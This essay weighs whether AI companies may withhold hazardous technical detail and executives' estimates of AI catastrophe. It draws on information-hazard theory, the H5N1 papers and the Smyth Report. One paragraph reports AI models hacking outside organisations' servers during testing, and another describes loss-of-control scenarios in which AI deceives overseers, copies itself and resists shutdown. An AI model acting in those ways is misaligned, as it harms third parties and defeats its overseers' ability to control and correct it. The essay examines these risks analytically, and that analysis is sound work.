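# Hazardous technical detail and overall judgments of AI catastrophic risk: what may be withheld and why

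## What AI company leaders have said about catastrophe, and what they hold back

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish some of what they learn about its dangers and withhold the rest. Much of what they withhold could help someone do harm, such as a working method for breaking into a computer system or the detailed results of testing whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon. The people who run these companies also have views on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Some have publicly given a percentage, while others have expressed only general concern. In September 2026, a departing researcher accused executives of sounding calmer in the press than they do in private. Few people dispute that a company should keep a weapons recipe secret, but there is much less agreement about whether the same reasoning covers a chief executive's opinion about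 the odds of disaster.

### What the companies build, and what could go wrong

The best-known AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Their products are built on large AI models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a stage called pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting enormous quantities of text and other data. Further training teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Engineers don't write the behaviour line by line. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that "we grow them more than we build them", and that developers therefore find the models hard to control. The newest models also work as agents,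 taking long series of actions on computers with little supervision.

In discussions of AI, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control over events. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Associated Press, published by ABC7, 2026) divides the scenarios into misuse and loss of control. In cases of misuse, people with criminal or hostile aims use AI to do what they could not have done without it, such as creating and spreading a disease that kills most of the world's population. In cases of loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, such a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down.

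Worry about controlling AI focuses on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend.

A published recipe directly helps someone who wants to poison people, whereas loss of control would come from what developers themselves train and release, and doesn't require a malicious reader. But a published training method could help a less careful developer build an uncontrollable system sooner.

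Recent incidents give some support to the fear of losing control. ABC7 reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and that days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing. People had switched off some guardrails in these cases, and the damage was small. How strongly these incidents support fears about the end of civilisation is a matter of judgment, and the reporter said that no one knows how reasonable those larger fears are.

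### The parts of an overall estimate

People in the AI industry still give numerical estimates of the danger. An overall estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. It is informally called "p(doom)", after the mathematical notation for probability. A complete estimate includes an outcome, a time span and a probability, and may include a condition, such as "if companies keep racing". It doesn't include evidence or an explanation of how the catastrophe would happen.

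The most quoted estimate from a chief executive is Amodei's. At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he replied, "I really hate that term," then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%.

Only the probability in that answer is precise. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's phrase is broader. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to include badly misused AI and threats to whole societal systems. The reported answer gives no time span, and its two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future. Amodei was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad. Anyone who quotes the 25% as a forecast of human extinction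 is describing a narrower outcome than he did.

Other well-known people have given similar estimates. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Musk puts it at up to 20%. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave no number but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". When the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). The narrower question drew the higher estimate, which suggests that such numbers depend heavily on wording.

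The meaning of these estimates also depends on who hears them. Axios wrote that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside the labs compare it with the risk they would accept from an aircraft or a drug, and by that standard 10% is alarming.

A single probability of catastrophe doesn't show how much the risk depends on what people do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like a throw of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argued that the risks depend on what developers and governments choose to do, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". An estimate that doesn't specify those choices therefore averages over them. To use invented figures, suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if companies act carefully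 and 45% if they race, and thinks the two equally likely. Their overall estimate is 25%, the same as that of someone who thinks the risk is 25% whatever anyone does. But the first person has a strong reason to want the race slowed, while the second has none.

A leader can also say what would lead to catastrophe without saying how likely it is. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die.

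The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is even less specific. Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many company heads signed it, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It gives no probability or date for extinction, so people could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. The organisers wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts already shared them, neither of which required a number.

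### The September 2026 resignation and the replies

On Tuesday, 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27, had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). In seven posts he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that the warning left the public "unsure what to do next". By 13 September it had 169 million views, according to the technology blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

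Among other charges, Coxon wrote that executives choose their words carefully with reporters so as "to sound sensible", but admit in private that they are afraid. This is one man's account of private conversations, and he had been at Anthropic for only a few months. Some readers suspected a publicity exercise for the company, but he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

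The resignation became a larger story when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* has the fullest quotation. Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In the same post, he called the risk from present models low, in line with Anthropic's published risk report. He feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement instead.

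Hubinger's figure is a better example of an overall estimate than Amodei's because it has a definite outcome (the death of all humans) and time span (ten years). The two halves of his post are consistent, because "low" refers to existing systems and "more than 10%" to systems that nobody has built yet. A reader who saw only one half would get a very different idea of what he thinks.

Neither man is an executive. Coxon was a researcher, and Hubinger leads a research team and was giving a personal view. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and also wrote in a personal capacity, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported. If Marks is right, executives' estimates may be higher than Hubinger's. But Marks was describing his superiors' beliefs, and his description is not a substitute for their own statements.

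The chief executives responded within days. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks, and warned of what a swarm of AI agents might be able to do within 6 to 12 months. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives publicly calling for a slowdown.

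A day later Amodei told CNN, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." That is an unusual thing for a chief executive to say about an employee who has just accused the company of gambling with lives, but it leaves unclear which of Coxon's claims Amodei accepts. paddo thinks he agrees only with the diagnosis, and Amodei's essay supports that reading. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The replies from Altman and Musk concern the speed of development and do not indicate what probability either man now gives to extinction.

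Amodei has presented openness about catastrophic risk as a duty. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said his optimism depended on AI leaders and governments being candid with people about the threats. In September he went further, saying in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* interview that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. Not everyone in the field sees a serious threat. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at his own company, AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded".

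### What the companies keep secret

The same companies are far more guarded about hazardous detail, meaning specific information that makes a harmful act easier. The clearest example is an unpatched software flaw. A developer whose model finds one in a widely used program normally tells the program's owner and waits for a fix before publishing, because anyone who read the description before then could use the flaw. AI models can now find and exploit such flaws on their own, so their developers hold more of this information than they used to.

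Companies also withhold much of what they learn from testing models on weapons-related biology. In this area, a conclusion is easy to separate from its evidence. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help a person with a science or engineering degree, but no specific training in biology, through "the whole process of producing a bioweapon" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). That warning is alarming, but it gives a weapon-maker no instructions. A transcript showing which steps a model explained correctly, and which questions elicited the explanation, could help a weapon-maker. Malicious users do exist. ABC7 reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

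AI companies also keep training methods and model weights secret. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's consent and try to remove its safeguards. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, "primarily" to improve the security around the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Companies have a commercial motive to keep their methods secret too, since rivals could copy them, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the secrecy is for safety.

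Leaders also have motives unrelated to safety for keeping an estimate quiet. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and Nolan notes that both it and OpenAI will have to disclose risks to investors before they sell shares. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, and an executive who named a figure could face the same reaction. Embarrassment and legal caution may explain much of the silence, but they don't justify it on grounds of public safety.

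The narrower safety argument for withholding an exploit or a laboratory protocol is that publishing it would give a usable means of harm to someone who lacks one. Amodei's 25% estimate contains neither an exploit nor a protocol. Does that argument ever apply to a number like his?

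## Information hazards and the case for withholding

People who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of print often call it an information hazard. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), gave the term its standard definition: a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom set aside the harm false information does because much of it is obvious.

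The definition requires only a risk of harm, so information can be a hazard even if it never causes any. *What are information hazards*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which counts as a hazard even if the technology later proves safe. It suggests the term "potential information hazard" when nobody can give a specific reason to expect harm, and it advises against calling a whole field, such as biology, an information hazard.

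### How true information can do harm

Bostrom classified information hazards partly by the kind of information transmitted. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or the plans for a hydrogen bomb. Most of the hazardous details that AI companies hold, including unpatched software flaws, are data hazards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be enough to guide a capable developer, and sometimes just knowing that such a bomb works helps.

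An attention hazard can come from facts that anyone could look up. An attacker has countless ways to do damage and has to find a good one. Bostrom argued that if a country talks constantly about defending itself against viral attacks, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

Other hazards depend on who is speaking and how they put it. A signaling hazard arises when people's words or actions reveal some hidden quality of theirs. In Bostrom's example, serious academics avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves, and important research goes undone. An evocation hazard arises from how something is presented, as when a vivid description of an event provokes reactions that a dry account would not.

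A chief executive's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe contains no data that would help someone build a weapon, and the idea that AI might be catastrophic is already familiar. If the estimate is hazardous, the likelier reasons are the attention it draws, what it reveals about the company, or the alarm it causes.

Many kinds of information are hazardous in this sense. Bostrom's examples range from information about pathogens to football scores, which his grandfather used to reveal before his father could watch the matches. He expressly did not assess how serious the harms are or "how they stack up against the many benefits of information". He wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", and that when partial information causes the harm, the remedy may be to provide more. A company that calls something an information hazard has therefore identified a possible harm,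 but it still has to show that the harm outweighs the benefit of people knowing.

### Whether a forecast is true information

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, which makes it hard to apply to a forecast of catastrophe. When Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, nobody could check the figure, and later events may not settle it either. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". No war came, but those odds implied at least an even chance of peace, so the outcome doesn't prove Kennedy wrong.

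Even if a belief later proves wrong, it can be true at the time that the leader holds it. The US Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Omnicare* (2015), a dispute over a company's statements to investors. According to the official summary in U.S. Reports, a statement of opinion doesn't become untrue because the opinion turns out wrong, but it always affirms one fact, "that the speaker actually holds the stated belief".

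"Amodei thinks the chance is 25%" can be true information in Bostrom's sense whatever happens. Any information hazard in it has to come from people learning what he thinks. If they mistake the number for a measurement, and it is badly wrong, the harm comes from an error and falls outside Bostrom's definition.

This also limits what the idea of an information hazard can excuse. An executive who privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% but tells reporters 2% is giving false information, not just withholding true information. An argument for withholding therefore does not justify misleading reassurance of the kind Coxon alleged.

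Some people think predictions call for the same care as inventions. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued this in a 2017 podcast, quoted in a reader's comment on MichaelA and Shovelain (2020), *Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do*. Critch imagined many skilled forecasters discovering, ahead of almost everyone, that human-level AI will probably be possible within ten years. He advised them to consult three trusted people and then slowly widen the circle, rather than write a blog post straight away. Such a forecast of when a technology will arrive gives a government or a rival much more to act on than one executive's impression of the odds of disaster.

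### The argument and its four tests

The case for keeping a weapons recipe secret rests on four premises about the recipe:

1. Someone could use it to do harm.
2. The people who would use it don't have it and wouldn't soon get it some other way.
3. The public can get what it needs without it.
4. Publishing it would do more harm than good.

If these premises are true, and if people shouldn't publish what does more harm than good, the recipe should stay secret. The same premises provide four tests for any other piece of information: whether it can be used for harm, whether it is new to those who would use it that way, whether the public purpose can be served without it, and whether publishing it would do more harm than good. The last test decides the matter but is hard to apply directly, so the first three break it into parts for which there is some evidence.

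One can also accept all four premises and resist the conclusion. Bostrom suggested that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry is that norms of truthful reporting are fragile. Each convenient exception might weaken them, even if it looked justified by itself.

### Usable for harm

How usable information is depends on who gets it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that only something like a state could build nuclear weapons, even with perfect knowledge, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software. They consider information high-risk if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available. Many attacks require several pieces of knowledge, so one piece matters less while many others remain unknown. The piece that is hardest to discover matters most, and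 it may be a laboratory skill that nobody has written down.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask similar questions about AI research: whether attackers would read and understand a publication, how much else they would need, and whether they could use knowledge meant for defence to improve an attack. Different parts of a single release can also help different people. A paper's central insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, the code helps people who couldn't have written it, and the trained weights help people who couldn't have paid for the training.

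Critics of this test can fairly object that nobody knows in advance what is usable. Lewis and colleagues accept that no clear line separates dangerous biology from the rest. Research into how a common medicine works might help someone make a pathogen resistant to it, and a harmless fact can become dangerous when a technique gets cheaper. Usability is therefore a matter of degree, though a blueprint is still far more usable than an opinion.

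Disclosure can also lead to harm through people who don't intend any. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. A rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory's research is well advanced and bring forward its own next investment. In the model, advanced laboratories lose more from a rival's pursuit than less advanced ones do, so they withhold warnings more often. Subsidies for reporting produce more warnings, but they also make each warning more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce that effect.

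Ding's result is theoretical, and the warnings in the model include verified evidence of a capability, which a bare percentage does not. Still, the result is a reason to consider that competitors might use a warning, even one that contains no instructions.

### New to those who would use it

MichaelA and Shovelain offer a quick rule for deciding when to worry about an information hazard. They first ask how potent the information is, meaning how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. If it is potent, they ask about its "counterfactual rarity", which depends on how many people already know it or will soon learn it anyway. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is extremely potent but no longer rare, so hiding it now would achieve nothing, and controlling access to nuclear materials makes more sense.

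Publication makes the biggest difference to people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". It is wide for a ready-made software exploit, because even a beginner can run one.

A common objection to withholding information is that determined attackers will find it anyway. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that a malicious group could do the same and that OpenAI's caution was futile.

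Shevlane and Dafoe think such arguments are too weak, because even if the most capable wrongdoers may not need the publication, many less capable ones do. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, since everyone in a field could make that excuse at once. In their view, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Lewis and colleagues add that even an easily rediscovered fact can be risky to publicise if many unsophisticated people might misuse it. The test is therefore whether the information is new to the likely misuser, who may know much less than an expert.

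### Unnecessary for the public purpose

Secrecy does the least harm when the public can learn what it needs from a safer version. A company can often describe a finding in general terms that convey its significance but leave out what someone could misuse. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing high-level insights from risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares this approach to that of drug companies, which keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on adverse events.

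An editor can remove the dangerous part of an exploit's description and keep the rest, but a bare probability is already a summary, so nothing remains if the leader removes the number. The leader could instead use words such as "serious" or "significant", but these, like the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, fit very different probabilities. A number given without reasons also leaves out the structure of the risk model, which some workshop participants thought is often more useful than the particular values in it.

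The main objection to this premise is that defenders may need the details that a company withholds. In 2013, researchers reported that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin and that existing antitoxins could not neutralise it. With the journal's permission, they left out the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to acquire the toxin, but this also severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues took the episode as a sign that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

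The same problem affects research on AI and weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scientists who test whether AI helps people develop biological or chemical weapons may inadvertently break security laws or treaties. They often test AI on harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and governments classify much of the other relevant data. These limits add to the already large uncertainty about how much AI increases the danger, and make outsiders rely more on the judgment of people who have seen the evidence. When the details are withheld for good reason, that can therefore be a reason to publish the conclusions those people draw from them.

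### More harmful than useful if published

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a company discovers a way to disable the computers of many hospitals at once, and one criminal group would use it. Having the method would raise the group's chance of a successful attack by 2 percentage points, and an attack would kill 1,000 people. If the group could get the method only from the company's publication, publishing would cause 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths. The group may already have the method, however, or be about to find it, so the full formula is:

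expected deaths from publishing = rarity × 0.02 × 1,000

Here rarity is the chance that the group would not get the method without the publication. Suppose also that publication would lead hospitals to protect themselves, which would save 5 lives on average.

| Rarity | Expected deaths from publishing | Expected lives saved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 5 | Withhold |
| 25% | 5 | 5 | Evenly balanced |
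| 10% | 2 | 5 | Publish |

The method is equally dangerous in every row, but as it becomes widely known it fails the novelty test, and there is no longer a case for keeping it secret. A more realistic calculation would also vary the benefit, because a warning helps hospitals more when criminals already know the method.

The result also depends on the alternatives. If a confidential warning to the hospitals would save 4 of the 5 lives, public release would save only 1 more, so even at a rarity of 10%, the company should warn the hospitals privately and withhold the method. The scale of the harm matters as well. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, publishing at a rarity of 10% causes 200 expected deaths.

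Lewis and colleagues use the same reasoning when they compare the botulinum toxin with a 2001 experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. They saw a new weapon of terror as the worst outcome from the toxin, and thought the balance might favour at least limited disclosure. The mousepox work raised the prospect of a vaccine-resistant smallpox that could threaten civilisation, so they set a higher bar for publishing it.

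If a piece of information doesn't help the criminals, then however rare it is, the 2 percentage points become zero, and so do the expected deaths by this route. For example, an executive's private opinion may be known to very few people and still be useless to an attacker.

The benefits of publication vary by field. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and distribute the fix automatically. Nothing comparable protects a city from a nuclear bomb, and the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are also hard to change. For example, criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to identify one another. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security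 in a significant fraction of cases.

Their comparison covers only misuse and protection against misuse. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and civilian control, and they say disclosure rules should preserve the accountability of AI laboratories. The omitted benefits may be small for an exploit, but they make up most of the case for publishing a leader's estimate of catastrophic risk.

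Secrecy can also backfire if people notice it. In the 1980s, the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir Bostrom calls "rather dull", helped make it a bestseller. It is hard to say how often this happens. According to a digest of the literature by Nonlinear, an organisation that starts projects on long-term risks, successful suppression leaves no visible cases to count.

### Who does the weighing

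The people who hold information usually supply the numbers for calculating whether to withhold it, and they may have other reasons to keep it secret. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, which makes them quick to see publication as a danger. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop raised the problem of legal liability, which can lead organisations to suppress information that would improve everyone's understanding of a risk. Lewis and colleagues regard uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it would usually be worse than overestimating it. But people who want secrecy for other reasons can also use that uncertainty to justify withholding information.

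Private judgment can also produce too much disclosure. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) imagine several well-meaning people who can each release the same harmful secret, and who each estimate the value of releasing it with some random error. If each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking release would do good, the chance that at least one of N people makes that mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, p is about 16%, and with four people the chance of a wrongful release is about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues advise such people to share their reasoning where they safely can, or to defer to the group or to an existing institution. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that by their own admission the historical record doesn't clearly support that advice.

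The unilateralist's curse applies less to a leader's estimate. Only the leader and any colleagues who have heard the estimate can disclose it, so the decision doesn't fall to the most reckless of many independent holders. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, which is more relevant here. When a project needs everyone to take part, one person's mistaken refusal can spoil it, as could happen with a comparison of every chief executive's estimate.

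Navaie proposes a procedure to stop the hazard exception from becoming "a cover for selective opacity". For each restriction, a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer would complete a written justification in five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how large the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- what level of disclosure the committee has chosen
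- when the committee will reconsider, or what would make it do so

A missing part would be grounds for refusing the restriction. The members would sign a public log showing that a restriction exists and what kind of material it covers. Anyone who challenged the decision could get a second review from a committee with at least half its members new to the case. This proposal is for research findings and still requires judgment, but it would let outsiders contest a claim of hazard without seeing the hazardous material. A company could easily complete the entry on misuse for an unpatched flaw. To restrict a chief executive's percentage estimate of catastrophic risk on the same terms, it would have to explain who could misuse the number and how.

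## Methods, results and the knowledge that something can be done

In the autumn of 2011, a US government advisory board had to decide which parts of some dangerous bird flu research to keep out of print. Two teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. It didn't pass easily between people, but the new results suggested that it might become able to.

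### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to review both. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board could only advise, because it had no legal authority over publication.

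According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. Bionity's *Science Editor-in-Chief Bruce Alberts on Publication of H5N1 Avian Influenza Research* (2011) reports that on 30 November 2011 the board asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations. The government made the advice public on 20 December. Its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) endorsed publishing the general conclusions and leaving out details that would let someone with bad intentions repeat the experiments. Officials also promised to work on a secure way to give the full details to researchers who needed them.

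The advice met strong resistance abroad. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The two teams clarified their findings and revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further corrections.

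NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't help anyone misuse the research in the near future, because the viruses described in the papers did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They said they would want to reconsider if a paper explained how to combine the two properties. They had also seen new evidence that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines, and they worried that American censorship would damage international cooperation on flu.

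The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could immediately be used to cause harm. They also doubted that the details would do much good soon, because existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and the virus might evolve differently in nature. So the two groups disagreed on the first and third of the four tests, which are whether an attacker could use the details and how much the public needed them.

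Ken Berns, a board member, told *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction had also proved unworkable, because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to the people who needed them and no agency would take on the job. This makes the reversal weaker evidence that the methods were safe to publish, because some members may have preferred open publication to a redaction that kept the details from people who could use them to protect others. The US health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April, *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

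### What the redaction would have left in print

The board never suggested hiding the result. Fouchier had already presented it at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The board also thought health officials needed it, because until then nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals.

But the same news would help anyone who wanted to make such a virus. The NSABB noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. A skilled laboratory that already had those techniques may have lacked only a reason to think they would work, and the "general conclusions" supplied one. Bostrom used the atomic bomb to illustrate this kind of idea hazard.

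Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, made a similar objection about a different experiment, in which a team built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory. Specialists already knew this was possible, since other scientists had assembled much larger genomes, but press coverage explained the implications to people who would not have made the connection. Esvelt suggested that the team might have published its evidence that horsepox worked as a vaccine in full, leaving out only where the virus came from.

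How much of the danger lies in the result and how much in the method depends on who is listening. Suppose a group would gain V from succeeding at some harmful project, which would cost it C to attempt. It thinks there is a probability q that the project is possible at all, and a probability s that it would succeed if the project is possible. It will go ahead only if

q × s × V > C

News that someone else has succeeded raises q to 1. A published method raises s and usually lowers C. The table uses invented figures, with V set at 100, for a project that is in fact possible.

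| What is public | q | s | Cost | Expected gain | Does the group try? | Its real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 50% | 20 | 10 | No | 0% |
| The result | 100% | 50% | 20 | 50 | Yes | 50% |
| The result and the method | 100% | 90% | 5 | 90 | Yes | 90% |

For this group, more of the danger comes from the result than from the method. But if the group had started out 80% sure that the project was possible, its expected gain would have been 40 and it would have tried anyway, so the announcement would have added nothing. A much less skilled group, with only a 2% chance of succeeding by itself, would still need the method after hearing the news, because its expected gain would be 2, too little to justify trying. News that a project is possible therefore matters most to capable people who doubted it, while methods matter most to people who couldn't have worked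 them out.

In the bird flu case, this supports only part of the objection. The result was hazardous, and redacting the papers would not have changed that. But withholding the methods and mutations would still have helped, because they could have saved a skilled laboratory a long search and made the work possible for a less skilled one. The best argument for publishing the result was that health officials couldn't prepare for a danger they didn't know was real.

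By December it was also too late to hide the news. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row over whether to release information can reveal to bad actors which approaches experts find most worrying. A journal that quietly declined the papers before the Malta conference would have had a better chance of containing the news, but those officials would not have learned of it.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

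The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 is the most famous case of a result revealing that something can be done. Britain was then holding ten German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, in a country house called Farm Hall, where hidden microphones recorded their conversations. Heisenberg at first doubted the news, but on 14 August he gave the others a broadly correct explanation of how the bomb could have worked. The news of success was not his only help, since he also had years of related research and a week of newspaper reports to draw on. But his wartime work hadn't taken him that far, and he now knew that a bomb could be built.

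The Soviet government learned less about feasibility from Hiroshima, because its spies had been reporting from inside the American project. Even so, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put the Soviet effort under a powerful new committee. The explosion had shown how valuable the weapon was, so the main change in the formula was to V, the value of success, since Soviet leaders already had good reason to think q was high.

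On 12 August, six days after Hiroshima, the US government released a long account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report covered the basic physics, the project's history and, in general terms, how the Americans had produced the bomb's explosive material. It left out the bomb's design and much of the engineering. Smyth argued in his preface that citizens were ultimately responsible for the nation's policy and couldn't decide wisely unless they were informed. He was separating what the public needed from what a bomb-maker needed, much as the NSABB tried to do 66 years later.

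The separation was imperfect, since an account of which approaches had succeeded could save another country years of work on the ones that hadn't. But most of the report's many pages helped a foreign bomb programme less than the explosion had. The two words "it works" can help a capable rival more than a book of background. The brevity of an executive's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is therefore not enough reason to consider it safe to publish.

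### Software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had to separate a result from its details on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with unusual skill at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. Engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

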